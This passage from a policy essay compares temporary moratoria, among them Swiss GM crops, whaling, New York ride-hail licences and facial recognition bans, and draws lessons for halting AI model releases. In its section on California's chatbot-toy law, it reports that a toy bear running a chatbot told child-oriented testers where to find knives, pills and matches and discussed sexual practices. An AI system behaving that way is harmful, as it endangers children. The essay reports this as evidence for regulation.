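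Home Health Care News' *A Narrower Freeze* (2026) describes the result as a sharper divide between providers inside Medicare and those trying to get in. CMS had announced that an operation in California had removed 145 providers connected with more than $703 million in payments. The article accepts that this justifies continued pressure on fraud, but not a nationwide freeze. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers, had supported a short freeze to give CMS time to develop better site visits and enrolment checks, but in September it asked CMS to end the freeze.

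### For-hire cars in New York

By 2018, Uber, Lyft and similar services had put many more cars on New York's streets. The City of New York found that drivers spent more than 40% of their working time looking for passengers, and that their incomes had fallen. In August the city stopped issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for 12 months, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The New York City Council's *Local Law 147 of 2018* (2018) ordered a study of traffic, safety, drivers' incomes and service in different parts of the city, to be carried out during the freeze.

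The law allowed a longer freeze than the "temporary cap" reported by the Associated Press (2018). The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission could keep limiting the number of licences on the basis of the study, provided it reviewed the number at least once a year, so an extension needed no further council vote. The commission continued the freeze in August 2019 and has reviewed it regularly since 2020.

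The exception for electric cars has changed repeatedly. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2024) says it introduced the exception in 2019 to cut carbon emissions and encourage companies to build charging stations. It removed the exception in June 2021, but added demand for electric cars and the supply of chargers to its regular reviews. In 2023 it planned to license electric cars without limit, but a judge blocked the plan that November, as Streetsblog NYC's *Judge blocks city from its plan to issue unlimited EV Uber Lyft* (2023) reported. The drivers' union wanted to keep the cap, and its director, Bhairavi Desai, said unlimited cars would bring back the debt and despair of the years before 2018. By September 2024 the commission had issued about 8,100 electric licences, 93% of them to individual drivers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Implementation and impact of the Green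 Rides EV for-hire vehicle license program* (2024).

The cap has now lasted more than eight years. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission kept it in place in its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026), with new licences generally available only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The city had 103,618 licensed vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Trips had grown by 4.6% in a year and work out at roughly 232 a month per vehicle, up from 218. The average wait had risen from 4.8 minutes to 5.4, still within the range of recent years.

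The commission's best argument for the cap is that drivers remain vulnerable. Until the commission changed its rules in 2025, app companies locked drivers out for part of the day to avoid minimum pay rules, and some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. More cars would presumably have made this worse. Yet its head told the council in 2024 that the electric cars had neither caused lockouts nor much reduced the share of time that drivers were busy. The city also now has more direct remedies for the problems of 2018. It has had a minimum pay rule since 2019, and drivers now pay to enter central Manhattan, where vehicle entries fell by 11% in 2025.

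Most of this is extension, under a power that the council granted openly, but the purpose of the freeze has also shifted somewhat. The law let the commission consider vehicle emissions when setting the number of licences, but the council did not freeze licences in 2018 to build a charging network. In February the commission concluded that more licences would not benefit "the industry and the city as a whole", a much looser standard than less traffic or better pay.

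### The advantage of already having a licence

A freeze on licences gives existing holders a reason to keep it, because they face fewer new rivals. Officials also know and consult them, while many of the businesses that would have entered don't exist yet and have no association to speak for them. The National Partnership for Healthcare & Hospice Innovation, which represents nonprofit hospices, was among the first to ask CMS for a moratorium. After six months it wanted the freeze to cover fewer areas and allow established providers more flexibility, according to Hospice News' *Hospices Cheer Moratorium Modifications; Concerns About Patient Access Persist* (2026). The November exception allowed more flexibility but did not reduce the area covered.

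Licence holders may profit from a freeze without having wanted it for that reason. The FCC had sound engineering reasons for its 1948 freeze, and many holders in New York are drivers with modest incomes. Holders also don't always gain the most. The freeze on specialty hospitals also protected general hospitals, which had been losing profitable patients to them. But an official deciding whether to renew a freeze will hear more from those it protects than from those it keeps out, which probably makes renewal more likely.

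A halt on releasing AI models can both help and hurt the same company. A station owner in 1949 stood to gain from a freeze on new stations, but an AI developer may be selling one model while it waits to release a better one. Whether the developer gains overall depends on its position when the halt begins. The company with the best model on the market keeps its lead, while a challenger about to overtake it loses the most. Some critics already accuse leading AI companies of seeking such an advantage.

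Drafters can reduce existing holders' advantage by restricting them too. The home health freeze of May 2026 at first stopped established agencies from opening branches, and the 2010 law limited the growth of existing doctor-owned hospitals. These restrictions hurt customers, and providers cited concern about patients' access to care as one reason to relax the branch rule. An AI moratorium would need a similar limit anyway, because without one a developer could release a new model as an update to an old one, which a company with nothing on the market could not do.

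A freeze also needs a rule for unfinished projects, because companies will rush to qualify as existing holders if a legislature announces it before it takes effect. To prevent this in 2003, Congress exempted only specialty hospitals that were in development about three weeks before its moratorium began, but at least 40 still asked for permission to continue developing or expanding. A halt on AI release would invite a faster rush, because a developer can put a finished model on sale in a day, perhaps before testers have finished with it. The cut-off would therefore have to be no later than the day of the announcement.

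## Moratoria on products and activities

A moratorium can continue long after the research behind it has finished. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops, and the government paid for research into their risks and benefits. The researchers reported in 2012 finding no risk specific to GM crops, but parliament has kept extending the moratorium, which now runs to the end of 2030. An international halt on commercial whaling, which governments promised to reassess by 1990, had lasted 40 years by January 2026.

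### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

In Switzerland, 55% of voters approved the popular initiative "for food from GM-free agriculture", according to Buhl's *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*. Until 27 November 2010, the authorities could not license GM plants, seeds or animals for farming, horticulture or forestry. Researchers could still run field trials, and importers could sell approved GM food and animal feed. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the federal biosafety committee (SECB), lists one GM soya and three GM maize strains as authorised. Allowing field trials suited a pause meant for research, because scientists could still study GM plants outdoors.

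Before the vote, people had argued that a moratorium would allow time to develop missing scientific knowledge. In December 2005 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, ordered a national research programme, NRP 59, which had 12 million francs and eventually ran 30 projects. But the first projects started only in the second half of 2007, and the last finished at the end of 2011, a year after the moratorium was due to expire. Vandals damaged a trial field near Zurich in 2008, and security for the field trials cost another 78 centimes for every franc of research.

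Parliament therefore extended the moratorium by three years in 2010. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) gives two main reasons: to let NRP 59 finish and to write rules for keeping GM crops apart from others. These were good reasons, since the research had been part of the case for the moratorium from the start. The Federal Council also noted that neither farmers nor consumers urgently needed GM crops. Every canton supported the extension, as did farmers', consumer and environmental organisations. Researchers opposed it, even though the government wanted the extra time partly for research.

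The results appeared in August 2012. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Utilité et risques de la dissémination des plantes génétiquement modifiées* (2013) reports that 11 of the projects looked for environmental hazards and found none that came from genetic modification as such. More than 1,000 foreign studies supported this finding. Twenty years of field trials around the world had revealed some harms, such as resistant pests and the spread of weeds after farmers overused herbicides, but conventional crops can cause these too. NRP 59 included no health experiments, but its reviewers found no sign in the foreign literature that GM crops on the market had harmed people or animals. They recommended long-term health monitoring once such crops were in use.

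The economic findings gave Switzerland little reason to hurry. Keeping GM and conventional crops apart would cost farmers an average of a few percent of production costs. This and the higher price of seed would roughly cancel out what they saved by growing GM crops. Only 20 to 30% of consumers would buy GM food, although 70 to 80% wanted to be free to choose. When a country loses so little by waiting, even a slight remaining doubt can justify waiting longer. But the programme's leaders warned of a less visible loss, that Swiss expertise in plant genetics might move abroad.

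In February 2012, six months before the report came out, Markus Ritter, a farmer and member of parliament, proposed extending the moratorium to 2017, and 121 of the 200 members of the lower house backed him. TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians* describes the reaction to the report. Greenpeace objected that the health studies were too short to reveal long-term effects and that industry had often paid for them. A representative of the farmers' union said its members did not oppose GM crops in principle, but that the crops did not yet make ecological, agricultural or economic sense. Better studies could have addressed Greenpeace's objection, which concerned risk, but the farmers' objection would normally be a reason not to buy the seed rather than to stop others from buying it.

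Parliament has now extended the moratorium five times.

| Decided | New end date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | To let NRP 59 finish and write rules on keeping crops apart |
| 2012 | End of 2017 | Continuing doubts about safety and usefulness |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | Doubts about growing GM and other crops side by side |
| 2022 | End of 2025 | To write approval rules for plants made with new techniques |
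| 2025 | End of 2030 | Those rules were late, and the EU had not settled its own |

The 2017 extension is the hardest to reconcile with the research. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* records that the government wanted more time because it was still unsure whether GM and conventional crops could coexist. NRP 59 had already concluded that they could, and had suggested setting aside zones for GM crops to reduce the cost. The government proposed such zones for the period after 2021. Parliament accepted the extension but rejected the zones, as Swissinfo's *Parliament backs extension of GMO moratorium* (2017) reported.

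Meanwhile, plant breeders acquired new tools, the best known of which is CRISPR. It cuts a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species, and the resulting plant may be indistinguishable from one with a natural mutation. Swiss law defines a GM organism by the method used to make it, so the government concluded that these plants were GM organisms too. The moratorium now covered products that nobody could have made when the public voted, although Parliament had not changed its substance since 2005.

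In 2022 parliament told the government to draft approval rules for these plants by mid-2024. The government missed the deadline, partly because it wanted to study a European proposal first, and then postponed the draft again to early 2026. In *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), the lower house's committee for science and education (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates) therefore proposed extending the moratorium by two years. The government asked for five, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Nobody in the upper house voted against. The committee had held no public consultation, partly because it already knew what the interested groups thought.

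Parliament is working on a law that covers only plants made with the new techniques, but the moratorium will keep the older kind of GM crop, which carries genes from other species, off Swiss farms until 2030. The legal scholars Isliker, Fischer and Hettich (2026) argue in *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* that the moratorium is no longer a proportionate way to protect health or the environment, because the evidence that GM plants are no riskier than others has grown steadily stronger.

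The moratorium had two purposes from the beginning, and whether the later extensions amount to mission creep depends on which one is used to judge them. As a pause for safety research, it should have ended soon after 2012, or at least once the government had written rules on coexistence. But the initiative's title also promised food from GM-free agriculture, a goal that did not depend on research, and the extensions still serve voters who wanted that in 2005.

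Outside pressure may do more than research to end Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops. The EU adopted looser rules for many CRISPR plants in 2026, and the plant scientist Bruno Studer warns that separate Swiss rules would mean more red tape for breeders and farmers (ETH Zurich, *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?*, 2026). In February 2026, GMO opponents submitted an initiative with 137,000 supporters that would require labels on GM products and a full risk assessment of every GM organism, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*. The initiative could lead to another national vote.

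### The European Union's unofficial halt

The EU stopped approving new GM products around the end of 1998 without passing a law or announcing how long the pause would last. In June 1999, five member states declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Companies could still apply and officials could still assess their products, but no application received final approval.

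The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They dated the halt from October 1998, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The European side first argued that no moratorium existed. It also argued, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that WTO members had a legitimate right to let GM products onto the market only after carefully assessing the risks.

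In September 2006, the WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium in practice from at least June 1999 until August 2003, when the panel was set up. According to InforMEA, a UN database on environmental law, the panel considered the moratorium general because it affected every application then pending, and unofficial because nobody had formally adopted it. In its view, the five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act.

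The panel ruled that this had caused "undue delay", in breach of a WTO agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. The ruling was narrower than supporters on either side sometimes suggest. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* notes that the WTO did not address whether GM products were safe. The panel dismissed the other claims against the general moratorium, and the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, which is sympathetic to restrictions, infers that a moratorium could still be lawful in some circumstances. Under the panel's rule, a government may take time to assess a product and may refuse it, but may not put off the decision indefinitely.

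The panel took a stricter view of six member states' bans on particular GM products. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these products and found no reason to forbid them. The panel concluded that the bans did not rest on proper risk assessments.

The EU's new labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn the next month. The five states had named a real exit condition, since the general halt ended soon after the EU met it. But many governments still objected to GM crops. For years ministers could not reach a qualified majority for or against new products, which left the Commission to approve them alone. In 2015 the EU changed the law to let member states ban the growing of a GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to argue that it was dangerous. More than half of them used this option for all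 or part of their territory.

An unofficial halt is especially hard to end because its opponents must first prove that it exists. It has no stated purpose to check against the evidence, and those responsible can treat each delay as a separate case. A regulator that left applications to release AI models unanswered would create the same difficulty. Requiring the regulator to decide each application by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal would prevent most of this difficulty.

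Switzerland's moratorium has not faced a WTO case. The Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates reports that the United States and Canada called the extension to 2025 protectionist. The Swiss government has said it cannot be sure whether the moratorium complies with WTO law, but the 2006 ruling does not apply to it directly, because Switzerland allows GM imports and restricts only cultivation.

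### Whaling since 1982

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for its member governments. In the 1970s it adopted a procedure for basing them on the state of each whale stock, but scientists often lacked the data to apply it. In 1982 members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* cites scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" as reasons for the decision. Like Switzerland's moratorium, this one involved both an open scientific question and a disagreement about values.

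The text, reproduced in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set a deadline of 1990 for a comprehensive assessment of the effects on whale stocks, after which the members would "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits". It set no date on which the zero limits would lapse. Changing them takes the same three-quarters majority that made the moratorium hard to adopt, and this requirement has protected it ever since. If 32 members vote, nine can keep it in force.

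The scientists largely did what the IWC had asked. In 1990 they estimated that about 760,000 minke whales lived in Antarctic waters, far more than any other large whale there, though they later put the figure for the 1990s and early 2000s at about 515,000. They also designed the Revised Management Procedure, a new way of setting catch limits. It needs only records of past catches and regular counts of whales, and it allows smaller catches when the counts are less certain. If a stock has fallen below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero. The scientists tested the procedure in computer simulations covering a century of whaling, including cases where the data were badly wrong.

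Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted the core of this procedure in 1992, according to its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994). At the same meeting, 16 of the 28 members present voted to set up a monitoring scheme before allowing any quotas, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Eleven abstained, and only Norway, which wanted to end the moratorium at once, voted against. Philip Hammond, the chairman of the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 because the IWC would not act on the committee's unanimous advice. The IWC approved the full procedure in 1994 but never wrote it into its binding rules, and its catch limits stayed at zero.

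Members who had voted for the moratorium to conserve stocks could reasonably insist on inspectors before lifting it. Russian scientists revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed tens of thousands of whales without reporting them, and a cautious catch limit does not protect whales if ships ignore it. But the members negotiated over the monitoring scheme for more than a decade without agreeing on one, and some of them did not want an agreement. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes a 1997 debate over a plan to let Norway and Japan hunt near their coasts under strict quotas while ending whaling for research. Environmental groups condemned the plan as a first step back to full-scale whaling.

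Opponents of whaling argue that whales are intelligent, social animals and that no method reliably kills them quickly at sea. This argument doesn't depend on whale numbers. Supporters reply that the 1946 treaty was meant to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way, and that members who reject whaling altogether are using a conservation body for another purpose. In 2018 the members voted by 40 to 27 for a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. This open shift in purpose needed only a simple majority because the declaration was not binding, whereas lifting the zero catch limits would still have required three-quarters.

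Some whaling countries stopped cooperating long before then. Japan began hunting in the Antarctic in 1987 under scientific research permits, Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and returned ten years later, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, according to the *2013 International Whaling Commission fact sheet* (2013). Japan left the IWC in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters. AI developers that voluntarily agreed to pause for testing could likewise leave the agreement if the other members refused to end the pause whatever the tests showed.

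The whaling moratorium has nonetheless done much of what conservationists wanted. Most countries no longer hunt whales commercially, and a return to quotas in the 1990s would have depended on inspectors who did not yet exist. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) quotes a campaigner saying the moratorium "literally saved the great whales from extinction", which is too strong for blue and humpback whales because the IWC had protected them since the 1960s.

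### Three moratoria that ended quickly

New Zealand held an inquiry before imposing its moratorium. In July 2001 a royal commission on genetic modification advised the government to proceed with caution, and the government responded with a two-year moratorium on applications to release GM organisms. The law set the moratorium to end on 29 October 2003, and officials were to use the time to write better rules. Thousands of people marched to demand an extension, and the Green Party campaigned for one, but the government let the moratorium lapse on time. A new law allowed the regulator to attach conditions to each release. No farmer grew a commercial GM crop in the next two decades, much as in Switzerland, but a company in New Zealand could apply for permission and have the regulator judge its crop.

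The US government suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010, five weeks after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a vast oil spill. The suspension was to last six months while officials investigated and tightened the safety rules. In June a judge blocked it, finding that the government had not shown why one rig's failure justified stopping every rig. The government issued a new version in July and lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks before it was due to end, after publishing new rules.

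Until 28 February 2011, no company got a permit for the kind of well the suspension had covered. Drillers complained of a "permitorium", and the effective halt lasted about nine months instead of six. Much of the delay was justified, because companies now had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed, which BP had failed to do for nearly three months, and the industry did not have suitable equipment ready until early 2011. The official dates leave out this delay and show the moratorium ending ahead of schedule.

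Germany moved fastest. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent decision to let nuclear reactors run longer and had the seven oldest switched off for three months. The Reactor Safety Commission then found that German reactors were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima's had been, though some were vulnerable to aircraft crashes. An ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, arguing that Fukushima had changed how people should judge a very unlikely disaster whose harm had no clear limit.

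Germany's parliament voted at the end of June to close every reactor by 2022, and the seven reactors closed under the moratorium never restarted. The country's last three reactors closed in April 2023. Critics noted that Merkel had announced the moratorium two weeks before an important state election, and courts later ruled that the temporary closure of one plant was unlawful because the authorities had not given its owner a hearing. But Germany never had to renew the moratorium, because within four months it had replaced it with a law that legislators defended as permanent.

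### When the research does not settle the argument

Research resolved at least some of the original doubts about genetically modified crops in Switzerland, commercial whaling and German nuclear reactors, but opponents still objected. Switzerland kept renewing its moratorium, the International Whaling Commission left its own in place, and Germany passed a permanent ban. The Swiss moratorium would have lapsed each time if parliament had done nothing, but large majorities wanted to keep it. New Zealand's government, by contrast, let its moratorium on genetically modified organisms end despite protests. Because these cases are well known, they may not be representative and cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

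There is a good case that they were entitled to do so. Scientists can estimate how likely a crop is to harm butterflies, but their expertise can't settle what kind of farming a country should have, or whether killing a whale for meat is acceptable. Anne Glover, then chief scientific adviser to the European Commission, says in the Swiss National Science Foundation's summary of NRP 59 that ethical, social and economic considerations also influence politics. She asks only that politicians explain themselves when they depart from the science. A referendum started the Swiss moratorium, and legislators have voted openly on every extension, so the decision has had the kind of regular review that Hamilton wanted for army funding.

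The main objection is that a series of temporary moratoria can avoid the constitutional test a permanent one would face. NRP 59's legal study concluded that a long-term moratorium would require amending the Swiss constitution, which generally provides for different kinds of farming to exist side by side. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The committee that proposed the latest extension defended it as constitutional partly because it would last only two years, but parliament then made it five, bringing the moratorium's total length to 25 years by the end of 2030.

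Values can justify keeping a restriction, but they are a poor reason to keep calling it a research pause. Researchers who spend years answering a question deserve to know whether the answer will affect the restriction. So do people who accept the restriction while they wait, since they might have opposed a permanent one. Germany's approach was more honest about this, whether or not closing the reactors was a mistake.

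Before the research begins, legislators could ask themselves what they would do with each possible result. If most of them would keep an AI model off the market even after it passed every safety test, a testing moratorium is the wrong instrument, and they should debate a lasting restriction instead. If they would accept a good result, they can write into the law that the moratorium ends a fixed number of months after a favourable report. Anyone who wanted to keep the restriction would then have to get a permanent law passed.

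## Moratoria on particular uses of AI

Most of the AI moratoria that have ended concerned facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. Between 2019 and 2021, a company, three American states and a city restricted its use by police or in schools, with widely varying results.

| Restriction | First term | Reason given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, police body cameras, from January 2020 | Three years | To keep cameras meant for police accountability from becoming surveillance tools | Lapsed in January 2023 |
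| Amazon, use by police, from June 2020 | One year | To give Congress time to write rules | Extended in May 2021 with no end date |
| New York State, schools, from December 2020 | Until July 2022 or an official decision after a study, whichever was later | To study privacy, civil rights and security | Ban on facial recognition in September 2023; other methods left to schools |
| New Orleans, police, from December 2020 | None | Police had hidden their use of it, and false matches were a risk | Loosened in July 2022 |
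| Virginia, local and campus police, from July 2021 | None, though lawmakers later called it a stopgap | To allow time for review | Loosened in 2022, under a law due to expire in July 2026 |

### Amazon's year for Congress

Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition service, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, reports that many activists and researchers thought such software was less accurate on women and people of colour. Amazon gave a different reason in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, saying that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give it enough time to do so. Groups searching for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the service.

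Congress passed no such rules that year. The halt was due to end on 10 June 2021, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021), but *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported that Amazon extended it in May "until further notice". The rules Amazon said it was waiting for still did not exist, so the extension was not mission creep. But Amazon repeated the mistake of the flu researchers of 2012 by setting no end date for the second term and naming no law that would be enough to end it.

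Microsoft and IBM also paused sales to police around the same time, but The Independent reported that most police departments bought from lesser-known firms. The three companies' pauses therefore affected few of the tools police used and probably put little pressure on Congress to act.

### A lapse in California and a study in New York

California's AB 1215 barred police from using facial recognition on body cameras or running the footage through it later. Police could still use the technology with other cameras, as Security Today's *California Becomes Third State to Ban Facial Recognition Software* (2019) pointed out. Supporters such as the ACLU of Southern California (2019) presented the law as a protection for the public. Its expiry did not depend on anyone completing research.

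In 2022 Senator Steven Bradford proposed making the ban permanent. ACLU California Action argued that body cameras produce blurred, wide-angle images, which make false matches more likely. It also cited research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finding that facial recognition was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men. Bradford's bill failed, and the moratorium expired on 1 January 2023.

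Phil Ting, the assembly member who had written the moratorium, complained that "we actually have no safeguards", according to Government Technology's *California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech*. He now proposed letting police use facial recognition in investigations, with restrictions but no sunset clause, according to Biometric Update's *California skeptic of facial recognition use by cops now sees an opportunity*. Another member, Lori Wilson, proposed restoring the ban. Neither bill became law, and the ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists Wilson's as inactive.

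The technology had not improved enough to explain the lapse. In 2023 an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "far from perfect" and cited recent studies of its errors. The lapse also fits poorly with the theory that legislators will renew a temporary law they dislike if the alternative is no rule at all, since California's legislators faced that alternative and still didn't renew the law.

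New York's law covered all biometric technology in schools, including fingerprint and voice recognition, with a few exceptions for staff. Under *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 106-B*, published by Public.Law, the education commissioner could not lift the moratorium until the state's technology office had reported on twelve topics. These included false matches among different groups, the cost of protecting the data and whether the technology made schools safer. The law set no deadline for the report, and the moratorium continued by default until the commissioner acted.

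The technology office reported on 7 August 2023, 13 months after the earliest date on which the moratorium could have ended. The commissioner, Betty Rosa, decided seven weeks later. In an order, the New York State Education Department (2023) barred schools from buying or using facial recognition but let them decide for themselves whether to use other biometrics. It cited a potentially higher rate of false matches for several groups, including children and people of colour, and the lack of information about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence.

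Newsday's *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023) and the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) accurately describe the same order. The study had allowed Rosa to separate facial recognition, which had known problems, from technologies that caused little concern, such as fingerprint readers.

The lack of evidence about preventing violence is a weaker ground for a lasting ban, because New York's schools could not supply any during the moratorium and still can't. Schools in other states could provide evidence, but Rosa's order applies until a commissioner replaces it, and it sets no date for review. Compliance during the moratorium is also in doubt. In the New York Civil Liberties Union commentary *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools*, Miguel and Schwarz accuse state officials, including the education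 department, of disregarding the law.

In March 2026 four state senators introduced a bill, *An Act to amend the state technology law* (New York State Senate, 2026), that would make the original moratorium permanent and delete the requirement for a study. It would again cover most biometrics, though it would let students and teachers log in to devices with a fingerprint. The bill would reverse the part of the 2023 decision that lifted restrictions.

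### Second thoughts in Virginia and New Orleans

A 2021 Virginia law barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Legislators passed it quickly and with little review during the pandemic, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), which represents the industry's view. Eight months after the law took effect, they voted to replace it. ID Tech's *Virginia Passes Revised Facial Recognition Bill* reports that lawmakers suggested they had always meant the ban to be temporary, though the law did not say so.

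The replacement allowed 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a body. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which sets the rules for the state police, forbids tracking a person in public in real time, and officers may not rely on a match to obtain a warrant. The software must have a true-positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test and perform about equally well across races and sexes. That rate measures how often software finds a person who is in the database, not how often it picks out an innocent person, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests. Requiring similar performance across groups partly addresses that problem, as does requiring a second examiner to confirm each match.

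Virginia's legislators also wanted to learn from use, but permitting a technology produces evidence only if people use it and report what happens. They ordered a study of police data, due by November 2025, but no police department had reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) therefore contains no analysis of use and no recommendations. In a survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used it, most often because they lacked the money or had never considered it. Of the three that had, two withheld their data to protect investigations and one did not know it had to report.

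The new permissions were themselves temporary. The code marked the state police rules as effective until 1 July 2026, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the whole 2022 act among laws expiring that year. The act had amended the 2021 ban, so its expiry presumably restored the ban. If so, Virginia's police lost a power that hardly any of them had used because of an expiry date set in 2022.

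New Orleans adopted its ban after the police department admitted hiding its use of facial recognition from the city council for years, according to the privacy campaign group EPIC (2022). All six council members present voted for the ban. In July 2022 the council voted four to two to let police use the software, with a judge's approval, to investigate 39 violent crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). The mayor had pushed for the change, and KVIA noted that homicides had risen since the ban. Higher crime may have made the technology seem more useful, but it did not affect false matches or whether the police could be trusted.

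Police also broke the new limits. The 2022 rules allowed only searches in specific cases, but EPIC's *Project Dystopia* reports that police used live facial recognition from a private camera network run by a nonprofit, Project NOLA. The council then considered an ordinance to permit live use. If a council legalises a practice after discovering a violation, police have less reason to respect the next limit.

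In a draft of its 2020 policy paper on AI, the European Commission suggested a moratorium of three to five years on facial recognition in public places while experts worked out how to assess its effects, but it dropped the idea from the published version. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act later set a lasting rule instead, forbidding police to use live facial recognition in public except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

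### California's moratorium on chatbot toys

In January 2026 California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots. The bill, SB 867, passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026), and lapses on 1 January 2031.

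The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling a toy that includes a "companion chatbot", meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The ban covers physical products for children under 16. The first version covered children under 12, as Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026) reported, and legislators amended the limit to 18 before settling on 16. These changes were not mission creep, because legislators made them openly before the moratorium began.

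Some of the evidence of danger came from a consumer group's tests of four toys in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that a teddy bear called Kumma told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sexual practices at length. Padilla wanted time to modernise the state's safety rules. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* also quotes Ted Lempert, head of the children's charity that sponsored the bill, saying the pause would give California time to get its standards right.

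But the law does not require anyone to write those standards. It doesn't order a study or name an agency, and it will lapse whether or not new rules are ready. Content filters and parental controls cannot make a covered toy legal. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that manufacturers therefore have no incentive to compete on safety, and predicts that lawmakers will be no closer to a solution in 2031. The claim about incentives goes too far, since companies can still sell toys elsewhere and prepare for the Californian market to reopen. But they don't know what standard to prepare for. Publishing the requirements well before 2031, as in Ranchordás's sunrise clauses, would let them design toys to meet those requirements.

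The second objection is stronger. California's body-camera moratorium also had a firm end date and required no study, and it left the state without the safeguards its author wanted. The toy law bars manufacture and makes no exception for research, so a Californian laboratory might break the law by building a chatbot toy to test. It could test one made elsewhere, because possessing such a toy is illegal only with intent to sell.

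A companion law may supply some of the missing evidence. Starting in January 2029, SB 1119 will require annual risk assessments and independent audits of chatbots directed to children, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026). Legislators could have two years of results before the toy moratorium ends. However, the audits will mostly cover chatbots on screens, and young children may respond differently to a talking toy.

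### What these cases can teach about withholding a model

Of the five restrictions on facial recognition, only New York's led to a decision based on a required study. Its law barred officials from lifting the moratorium until the study was complete, after which a single commissioner could act on the findings. A moratorium on releasing an AI model could work the same way, with a deadline for the study so that delays could not extend the restriction indefinitely.

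These cases are much less useful for estimating what people would lose under a broader moratorium. A school that cannot use facial recognition can still lock its doors or hire a guard. Withholding a general-purpose model would deprive people of all its uses, from writing software to medical research, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would also limit what outsiders could learn. While New York's schools waited, people elsewhere kept using facial recognition, and researchers could study the results. If every developer withheld its newest models, researchers would have no such comparison.

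A halt on releasing frontier models might be easier to enforce than a ban on one use, because officials would have to watch only a few developers. Enforcing a ban on one use means watching everyone who might break it, and New Orleans struggled to watch even its own police. But a halt would have to include nearly all frontier developers, or customers would turn to those still releasing models, as police departments could turn to other vendors after Amazon's halt.

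The choice between restricting a use and withholding a model also depends on the source of the danger. The toy bear Kumma ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that many adults used without trouble, and much of the danger came from putting it in a product for small children. OpenAI already said that children under 13 could not use its models, but GPT-4o was still used in the bear. A law against such toys addresses this danger and leaves the model available to everyone else. Restricting a use would be a poor defence against a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, because anyone with access might use it that way in private.

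## Frontier models withheld or withdrawn, 2023 to 2026

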